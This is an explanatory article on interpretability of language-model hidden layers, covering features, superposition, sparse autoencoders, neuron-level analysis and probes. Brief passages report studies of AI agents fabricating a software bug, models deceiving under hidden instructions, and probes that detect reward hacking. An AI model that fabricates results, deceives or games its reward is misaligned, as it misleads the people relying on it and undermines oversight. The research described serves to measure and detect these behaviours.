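# Features in the hidden layers of neural networks, and how far training can change them

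## What hidden layers hold and what it means to change them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The hidden layers sit between the input and those probabilities. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and some patterns in these lists track things a person can name, such as the language of a passage, the Golden Gate Bridge or a bug in a piece of code. Researchers call these patterns features. Those who work in mechanistic interpretability study features to work out how a trained network computes its answers, and some also try to change the features they find.

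### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. Given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model should continue with "8". A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. The model then looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in a table called the embedding. In Llama 2-7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, each vector has 4,096 numbers and the model has 32 layers.

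From then on the model keeps one running vector for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own. Every layer reads from it and adds a result back, so at any depth it is the sum of the original embedding and everything earlier layers have added.

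A layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head adds to position i the vector

W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V · x_j

Here x_j is the residual stream at position j, A_ij is the share of position i's attention that goes to position j, and W_V and W_O are fixed matrices that determine what the head copies and how it writes the copy. In this way, a head can bring information from "legs" and "webs" to the position of "is".

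The second part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, works on each position separately. It typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has numbers. In the simplest design, each neuron multiplies the numbers in the residual stream by its own input weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The block multiplies the resulting number by the neuron's fixed output vector and adds the product to the residual stream.

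After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the residual stream at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities. If the model has worked correctly, "8" gets the highest probability.

### Activations, features and directions

A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a given input. They differ from the weights, which are the entries of the model's matrices and stay the same for every input until further training changes them.

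*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that the field has no agreed formal definition of "feature". Researchers usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction, a fixed vector in the space of activations, and that the feature's strength in a given activation is the projection of the activation onto that direction. This is the linear representation hypothesis. It may not hold for every concept or every layer, but *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) argues that practical work needs only the weaker claim that the hypothesis is approximately right often enough for interventions to work.

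The arithmetic is the same with four numbers as with four thousand. Suppose the activation is h = (3, −1, 2, 0), and the direction for "spider" is d = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1. To read the feature's strength, multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up:

h · d = 1.5 − 0.5 + 1 + 0 = 2

Adding three times the direction to the activation gives h + 3d = (4.5, 0.5, 3.5, 1.5), whose strength along d is 2.25 + 0.25 + 1.75 + 0.75 = 5. The strength rises by 3, the multiple added, because d has length 1. Subtracting 2d from the original activation gives (2, −2, 1, −1), whose strength along d is zero. Researchers call this kind of removal ablation.

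Suppose a second feature lies along f = (1, 0, 0, 0). As a side effect, the same edit raises this feature's strength from 3 to 4.5, because f and d partly overlap. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store more features than they have neurons, which makes such overlaps unavoidable.

A neuron is a natural place to look for a feature because its activation is a single number that researchers can track across many texts. The individual numbers in the residual stream are not, because, as Elhage and colleagues note, rotating the whole space along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers disagree about whether neurons are good units. Many prefer directions that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, learns from the activations, but Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the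 Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are just as sparse a set of units.

### Early, middle and late layers

Activations hold different information at different depths. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) reported experiments that deleted and swapped whole layers, and proposed four stages: joining word fragments, building up features from context, turning those features into candidate predictions, and sharpening the final choice. Later studies have added detail to parts of this account.

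The first stage is now fairly well understood. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, took words that Llama 2-7B normally receives as one token and fed them in as two. They compared the activation near the end of the network with the one for the intact word, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. "Poor", split into "po" and "or", scored 0.91, while "error", split into "err" and "or", scored 0.48. They then copied the attention output of a single early layer, at the position of the shared fragment "or", from the successful run ("poor") into the failed one ("error"). Over 6,409 such pairs, the copy closed 53% of the gap between the failed run's activation and the successful run's word. In their account, attention carries over a weak signal about the first fragment, and the MLP block combines it with the second. Across twelve models, this joining happened in the first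 6 to 30% of the layers.

Middle layers tend to hold more abstract content. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) compared activations for the same symbolic rules in different vocabularies and found that information about the rule, independent of the wording, was clearest in internal layers. The pattern across layers varied between models and was noisy in one Gemma model. Activations from the middle layers are also the most useful for tasks outside the model. In *Layer by Layer* (2025), some intermediate layer beat the final one on nearly every task, by 2 to 16% on average.

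*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* studied Anthropic's Claude models using a readout that lists the words an activation disposes the model to say. For the sentence about webs, the list at intermediate layers included "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. On a depth scale from 0 to 100, the study places this kind of persistent, abstract content between about 38 and 92. At later layers, the activations mostly encode the word the model is about to output. At earlier layers, the readout is largely noise, and the researchers do not know whether those layers lack such content or their method misses it. These bands describe tendencies, and their edges vary from model to model.

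### What training does to the weights

A model's weights start out as random numbers. Training runs the model on a batch of examples, computes a loss (a number that measures how badly it did) and works out the gradient, which gives for each weight w the rate at which the loss L would change if that weight rose. Every weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

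where η sets the size of the step. No term in this rule refers to a feature. Features form, or change, because some arrangements of weights lower the loss more than others.

The stages of training differ in their data and their loss. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its data and intermediate versions are public for every stage (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Pre-training comes first and is by far the longest stage, at up to 5.9 trillion tokens of crawled text, scientific papers and other documents. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that token is "8", a model that gave it a probability of 0.25 has a loss of about 1.39, and one that gave it 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11.

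Mid-training keeps this loss but changes the data. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pre-training and post-training that mixes more specialised data with general data. For Olmo 3, it meant training on 100 billion tokens weighted towards code, mathematics and question answering, which already included some instructions and worked reasoning. The model then trained on a further 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on its size, to learn to handle long documents.

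Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually in several steps. First, the model learns to imitate demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers. The smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model was trained on about 2.27 million demonstrations, many with answers written by other models. Preference training comes next and uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. Its loss falls when the better answer becomes more probable relative to the worse one. Ettinger and colleagues used 200,000 prompts, with the better answers from a large model and the worse ones from a very small model of the same family. Training Olmo 3 further to imitate the large model's answers had made it worse, but training it on the contrast between those answers and the small model's improved it.

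In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a program or another model scores them. Olmo 3's training used roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and chat. The method compares several answers to the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The model can't learn from a group in which every answer gets the same score, so the team dropped such groups.

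Any of these updates can change any weight in the model, but they differ in how many weights they change. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after each stage of training in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*. Training on demonstrations left 6 to 15% of the weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning and preference training left 68.5 to 96% unchanged. The changes from reinforcement learning and preference training were spread across nearly all layers and matrices.

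Part of that difference comes from rounding. Models commonly store weights in a 16-bit format, and *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) shows that this format rounds away changes smaller than about 1/256 of a weight. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that rounding only amplifies the pattern, and that reinforcement learning itself favors changing certain weights. Studies also disagree about where the changes occur. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that both kinds of training changed the intermediate layers most, and that training on demonstrations also altered the output matrix considerably. These findings don't identify which features changed, because a feature depends on many weights and a single weight can serve many features.

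### Three senses of adjusting, and two tests

Adjusting a feature can mean three things. The first is editing the activations during a run, as in the four-number example. This is called steering when the edit adds a direction. It leaves the weights unchanged, so the effect ends when the edit does. Ostermann and colleagues class steering as a form of model adaptation, alongside fine-tuning, which changes the weights, and prompting, which changes the input. The second is shaping the weights while the features are still forming, through choices made in pre-training and mid-training. The third is changing the weights of a model that already has its features, as post-training does.

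Training can change more about a feature than editing activations can. Adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations changes how strong the feature is at one place in one run. A weight update can change which inputs make the feature strong, the direction it lies along, and how later layers use it.

Training is also less direct. Sharkey and colleagues observe that developers design the training process but not the mechanisms it produces. A team that wants a model to represent honesty more strongly can pick documents, write a loss or alter the architecture, but must then inspect the model to see what formed. Even when the loss measures activations, the training procedure still finds the weights that lower it.

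To test a claim that someone has adjusted a feature, researchers therefore need to check both whether the model's behaviour changed and whether it changed through the targeted feature. The first can happen without the second, for example if the model learns to avoid certain phrases while the feature behind them stays the same.

*Verbalizable Representations* describes an experiment that applied both tests. The researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections that drew on Anthropic's written principles. They then evaluated it, without asking it to reflect, on 27 transcripts in which an AI agent had fabricated a software bug and the model had to write a progress report. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 means presenting the fabrication as real. For the second test, they ablated 176 directions that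 had grown stronger in training, all for words related to ethics and reflection. The trained model's score rose to 0.22, while the untrained model's stayed at 0.25, which is good evidence that most of the improvement depended on those directions.

On another benchmark, of 100 role-plays with a hidden instruction to deceive, the result was weaker. Training cut the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05. Ablating 63 such directions raised it to 0.23, but it also raised the untrained model's score to 0.48, so the gap between the two models narrowed only from 0.33 to 0.25. Most of the change in behaviour seems to depend on something other than the ablated directions, either related concepts missing from the researchers' word list or changes that their readout does not capture.

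## Choosing the unit to study: single neurons or learned directions

To test whether a change went through a particular feature, researchers must first decide what counts as a feature. The main candidates are MLP neurons and the directions that sparse autoencoders learn. From about 2022, the field moved towards learned directions because neurons seemed too hard to interpret. In late 2025 and 2026, several groups argued that the field had misjudged neurons.

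### Why neurons fell out of favour

Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and a neuron with a single meaning monosemantic.

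The leading explanation was the superposition hypothesis, that features outnumber neurons and so have to overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that this happens in very small networks of the form

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x lists the strengths of n features, and h has m numbers, fewer than n. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training pushes x′ to match x. When most features were active on most inputs, the network gave each of the m most important ones its own dimension and dropped the rest. It stored more than m features, with some overlap, when each was rarely active. Without the ReLU, the network never stored more than m features.

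The smallest interesting case has three features in two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The dot product of any two of these directions is cos 120° = −½. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, then h = (1, 0), and reading the three strengths off h gives 1, −½ and −½. The two values of −½ are interference, and the ReLU sets them to zero, so the network recovers the input exactly. If features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1, then h = (½, √3/2) and the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so both features come out at half their true strength. If all three are active with strength 1, the vectors cancel, so h = (0, 0) and all three outputs are zero.

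This arrangement reduces error when features rarely occur together, but can increase it when they often do. Suppose each strength is either 0 or 1, the features occur independently and the biases are zero. If each feature is active on 5% of inputs, the triangle has an average squared error of about 0.004, compared with 0.05 for a network that gives two features a dimension each and ignores the third. If each feature is active on half of all inputs, the triangle's error is slightly higher, at 0.56 compared with 0.50.

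Elhage and colleagues also defined how much of a dimension each feature gets:

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

where W_i is the feature's direction and Ŵ_i is the same direction scaled to length 1. In the triangle, this is 1 / (1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔, and three features at two thirds each fill the two dimensions. Their trained networks settled on triangles, on pairs of opposite directions (½ each) and on pentagons (⅖ each). They warned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

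A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, though the two are easy to confuse. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines superposition as a network linearly representing more features than its activations have dimensions, which makes it a property of a whole layer. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally likely inputs that each require a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one input, the best achievable loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours a neuron that responds to two inputs. When the group trained models with very sparse activations, down to one active neuron at a time, superposition disappeared but the neurons stayed polysemantic. They concluded that it was better to leave the model unchanged and decompose its activations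 afterwards.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. The model under study stays fixed while the SAE trains. For an activation x, the encoder computes a strength for every entry:

f_i(x) = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)_i

The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from those strengths:

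x̂ = b_d + Σ_i f_i(x) · d_i

Each d_i is a direction of length 1, and training sets the directions along with the encoder matrix W_e and the biases b_d and b_e. The loss has two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x)

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second, the sparsity penalty, is λ times the total strength of the features. The triangle above shows why this penalty is necessary. Its three directions add up to zero, so the activation (1, 0) equals both d₁ and 2d₁ + d₂ + d₃. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so training pushes towards the first, which uses a single feature.

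Bricken and colleagues applied this to a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries, and closely examined a dictionary with 4,096 entries. Some entries stopped firing during training, and the team reset them to match activations that the SAE was reconstructing badly. Many later SAEs keep only the k largest strengths for each activation instead of using a penalty.

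Dictionary entries come without labels, so researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages where an entry is strongest and ask a language model what they have in common. They then score the label. In simulation scoring, a language model predicts the entry's strength on each token from the label alone, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. Because simulation takes a lot of compute, many groups use detection, in which the language model only picks out the passages where the entry fires, or fuzzing, in which it judges whether the tokens highlighted in a passage are the ones where the entry fires.

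### Faults of learned dictionaries

The dictionary never reconstructs the activation perfectly, and the part it misses has no label. When Arora and colleagues traced computations through SAE entries, they had to treat this missing part as a separate unit.

The pressure for sparsity can also distort the entries. A dictionary might have one entry for words that begin with S and another for the word "snake". Both should be active on "snake", but sparsity favors one active entry over two. Training can therefore fold the S direction into the "snake" entry and leave the general entry inactive on that word. This is called feature absorption, and anyone who monitors the general entry will miss cases without warning. In feature splitting, a single concept is divided among several entries.

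The first letters of words are a convenient test for both faults because the right answer is always known. In the usual procedure, described in *Tree SAE* (2026), researchers pick the entries that best predict a given first letter and count the words on which those entries fail. They record a split when adding another entry raises the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03. Newer designs reduce both faults. *C²R* (2026), which adds a loss term for consistency between samples, had the lowest rates of absorption and splitting among the methods that still reconstructed activations well.

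A more basic worry is that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features. They also trained SAEs on real activations while holding either the directions or the firing patterns at random values. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for normal SAEs. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that two SAEs can function alike but contain different features.

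The scores can be high even when the model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They trained SAEs on both versions, labelled 100 sampled entries from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. In many settings the trained and random models got similar scores, and the gap was narrower in larger models. In a control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, scores fell to near chance.

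A random network still treats the same token in much the same way each time, so an SAE entry can track one word and earn an accurate label. When Heap and colleagues measured how many distinct tokens each entry responded to, they found that entries in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens in trained models, but stayed tied to one or a few in random models. A high score is therefore evidence that the label fits the entry, but little evidence that training produced the feature or that the model uses it. The problem extends beyond SAEs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) lists probing and even causal analyses among the methods that can yield plausible explanations of random networks.

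### The return to neurons

The neurons in most current language models differ from the simple kind. A gated neuron, or SwiGLU neuron, has two sets of input weights, the gate g and the "up" weights u. Its activation is

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones to nearly zero. The gate, g · x, therefore controls how strongly the neuron responds, and when g · x is positive, u · x determines the sign of the activation. With g · x = 3 and u · x = −2, the activation is about −5.7. With g · x = −3 and the same u · x, it is about 0.28.

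The sign matters because a positive activation adds a multiple of the neuron's output vector w to the residual stream and a negative one subtracts it, so one neuron can do two jobs. Researchers now often treat the two signs as separate units, called poles. Each pole also has its own input direction. When the gate is well open, the activation is close to

(g · x)(u · x) = ¼ [((u + g) · x)² − ((u − g) · x)²]

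so strong positive activations depend on the direction u + g and strong negative ones on u − g. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses these sums and differences as the neuron's effective input directions.

An influential case for neurons came from Arora and colleagues at the research lab Transluce, whose work on it dates back to November 2025. They used a test of grammar in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". The researchers estimated how much each neuron contributed to that preference, kept the top scorers and set all other neurons to their average activations. They then computed

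faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong verbs, C is the model with only the chosen neurons intact, M is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with every neuron at its average. About 200 neurons were enough for a faithfulness close to 1, and averaging out those 200 alone removed nearly all of the preference.

Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because they measured the MLP block's output, after the neurons' contributions have been added together. Circuits built from those outputs needed about 100 times as many units as circuits built from SAE features. Arora and colleagues narrowed this gap by measuring the neurons' own activations, and eliminated the rest with a more accurate way of estimating contributions.

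They also studied a two-step question, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method picked out 257 neurons. They chose 23 with informative descriptions and sorted these into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing the group for the general idea of a state did not alter the top answer. Across 50 such questions, adjusting one "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. The researchers concede that a fairly complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

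The dispute reached a wide audience in October 2026 with *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata had helped build the older view. According to the essay, in 2023 a rater in Bricken and colleagues' study could form no hypothesis about the median neuron, and a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata now estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs, with 2 to 4% not yet understood. Cammarata treats these figures as rough because they depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

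Cammarata argues that most of what looks polysemantic comes from the way neurons grow during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and later also "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated inputs. Cammarata similarly reinterprets the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of a V shape that cats and cars share. After ordinary improvements to InceptionV1's architecture, with the same size and training data, at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

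An ingenious person can find something in common between almost any two inputs, so explanations of this kind need tests that they could fail. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, November 2026) reports several. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router in each layer sends every token to a few of many small MLP blocks, called experts. In each layer, the experts chosen for a token have 4,096 neurons in total. When the researchers kept only the 320 with the strongest activations, or about 7.8%, and set the others to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

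To count a neuron's functions, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output, and grouped the results into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One exception was a neuron for Colorado that occasionally served for tornadoes. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and a second model used it to predict the neuron's behaviour. The second model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, but this test was easy because random text is seldom about a given neuron's subject. In a harder test, replacing the neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

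In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what a neuron outputs instead of what activates it. They used the J-lens, the word readout that revealed "spider" in the sentence about webs. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, because it responds both to a prompt about the password cracker John the Ripper and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", a name that an automated description based on the neuron's inputs did not mention.

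In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This figure covers only concepts contributed at the same moment, so some neurons could still be polysemantic, contributing one concept in one text and a different one in another. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Individual facts were spread over many neurons, as earlier researchers had found, but those neurons mostly stood for concepts related to the fact.

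### Objections

Some researchers thought Cammarata's essay claimed too much. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture significantly. Cammarata has acknowledged that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

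The most detailed challenge concerns scale. Tigges and colleagues took their sparsity figures from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, measuring how many neurons each had to keep for each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In all four families of ordinary ("dense") models, the required share of neurons fell as models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. The required number still rose, because larger models have so many more neurons.

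| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

These counts cover everything the model does to predict a token. A narrow question, such as which verb form it prefers, can involve far fewer neurons, as the 200 in the grammar test suggest. But by these counts, a complete account of a large model's prediction would include hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if each had a clear meaning.

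In the same study, inneratom-ai also questions how well the 7.8% figure represents the whole model. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert, which processes every token, untouched. Counting that expert raised the share of active neurons kept to about 18%, although ranking all the neurons together lowered it to 12% for the same loss. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. Grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The group has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the router depends much less on which token it receives.

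testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that the choice of test data decides how interpretable a model looks. On familiar text, a description of a neuron may add little to what a person could learn by reading the prompt. The reason for studying a model's internals is to anticipate its behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so the critic proposes testing on patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself, gibberish, jailbreaks and the documents that developers emphasise in later training. This seems right as a standard for future tests, though it does not show that neurons would fail them.

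Direct evidence also favours dictionaries. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 481 people, who saw the images that most activated a unit and had to work out what they had in common and pick out new images that shared it. People did consistently better with dictionary directions than with neurons, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. The networks were ResNet50 and VGG16, two older image classifiers, so the result may not hold for the gated neurons of current language models.

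Researchers may disagree partly because they are looking at different parts of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons. The residual stream must compress more because it has fewer dimensions than an MLP block has neurons and carries the output of every layer. Superposition everywhere would also create too much interference. If this is correct, MLP neurons can be fairly clean, while the stream they read from and write to still needs another method.

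### Which unit suits which job

Neurons are now a reasonable place to start when tracing how a model arrives at an answer. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* compared the strongest neurons, split by sign, with transcoders, which are relatives of the SAE that learn to reproduce an MLP block's output from its input. The neurons explained less of the variance in the block's output, but replacing the block with them changed the model's predictions less than replacing it with transcoders did. The part of the output that the neurons miss therefore seems to matter less for predictions than the part the transcoders miss.

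In the same comparison, learned dictionaries were better than neurons at detecting fine-grained concepts, such as particular pairs of adjacent words, although neurons matched or beat them at picking out labelled concepts in general. Transcoders may also have an advantage in early layers.

When researchers know what they are looking for and have labelled examples, a trained classifier usually detects it better than neurons do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used no labels when choosing neurons to detect harmful text. These neurons generally did better than keyword and similarity search but usually worse than trained classifiers. For steering, the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods.

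Single coordinates have no special meaning in the residual stream, so researchers have to use directions there. Neurons have a practical advantage in studies of training, because every saved version of a model already has them. A dictionary of directions fitted to one version may describe the next one poorly, and Arora and colleagues note that applying dictionaries throughout training takes extra computation.

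## Reading a feature: probes, word readouts and text descriptions

The activation of a neuron or a dictionary entry is a single number, and someone still has to work out what it stands for. Three other methods turn an activation into something a person can read. A probe tests for a property that the researcher chose in advance, such as whether a statement is true. The J-lens lists words that the activation makes the model more likely to say. A natural language autoencoder writes a few short paragraphs about the activation. A reading from any of these methods may reflect the method as well as the activation, since a probe can memorise its training examples and an autoencoder can write claims that the activation doesn't support.

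### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a labelled property from an activation. To test whether a model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones, a researcher runs statements of both kinds through the model and saves the activation for each at one layer and one token position. Researchers often use the last token because tokens in these models can't attend to later ones, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole statement. To choose a layer, they often train a probe at every layer and compare the results on held-out examples.

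The quickest way to fit a probe is to average the activations for each class and subtract:

d = μ₊ − μ₋

where μ₊ is the mean for true statements and μ₋ the mean for false ones. A new activation h counts as true if h · d is above the value halfway between the two means. Suppose the means are (3, 1, 2, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0). Then d = (2, 0, 2, 0), the halfway point is (2, 1, 1, 0), and the threshold is 4 + 2 = 6. The activation (3, −1, 2, 0) scores 6 + 4 = 10, so the probe labels it true.

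Logistic regression instead learns the direction w and an offset b:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

Here p is the probability that the statement is true, and training adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. Logistic regression can give less weight to numbers that vary a lot within each class, while the difference of means ignores that variation. This flexibility often helps on data like the training set, but it also lets the probe fit quirks of that set.

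Either kind of probe can learn the wrong property. If most of the true statements are about cities and most of the false ones are about animals, the probe may detect cities instead of truth. Testing it on held-out examples from the same collection won't reveal the problem, because they have the same flaw, so researchers need a final test on a different distribution, such as statements on other subjects, in another language, or in the middle of a conversation.

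Collecting good labels is usually the part of building a probe that takes the most work. Running the probe takes little computation. For a model with 4,096 numbers in its residual stream, one probe reading takes 4,096 multiplications, while a model of that size does several billion per token. This makes probes attractive for monitoring models in use. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), for example, describes probes that detect in real time when a model is getting a high score by cheating at its task.

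A classifier can also take the feature strengths from a sparse autoencoder as its input. In a 2024 report in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers used this method to detect text about biological weapons. They found that the autoencoder's features had advantages in a few situations but made the system considerably more complex, and that classifiers on the raw activations were a strong baseline.

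### Control tasks

A flexible enough probe can learn almost any labelling if the activation preserves the information in the input, so high accuracy may show only that the probe is good at learning. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They worked with ELMo, a 2018 language model that is not a transformer, but the same reasoning applies to current models.

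Their main task was to tell which of 45 part-of-speech tags a word has in its sentence. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a tag drawn at random, which the word kept in every sentence. "Walk" might be a preposition everywhere, for instance. ELMo could not have learned these arbitrary pairings, so a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

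selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes score about equally well on the real task. But the control task shows that the probe with 1,000 hidden units could memorise an arbitrary tag for most words, so its 97.3% on the real task is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units lowered the score by 0.1 points on the real task and 12.2 points on the control. Dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that randomly switches off units during training, did not reliably help.

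A probe can also do quite well on the real task by memorising each word's tag, because many words nearly always have the same one. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to label "walk" a verb without using any information about the word's role in the sentence. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, Hewitt and Liang's probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real labels and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7.

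Control tasks can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate at tagging on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% compared with 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 compared with 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be slightly higher on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

Later papers questioned what selectivity measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task removes ambiguity. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but it always has the same tag in the control task, so a probe that only memorises each word's tag does best. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when a randomly initialised model replaced the trained one. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the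 probe, and a low selectivity score could partly mean that the model's activations make words easy to identify.

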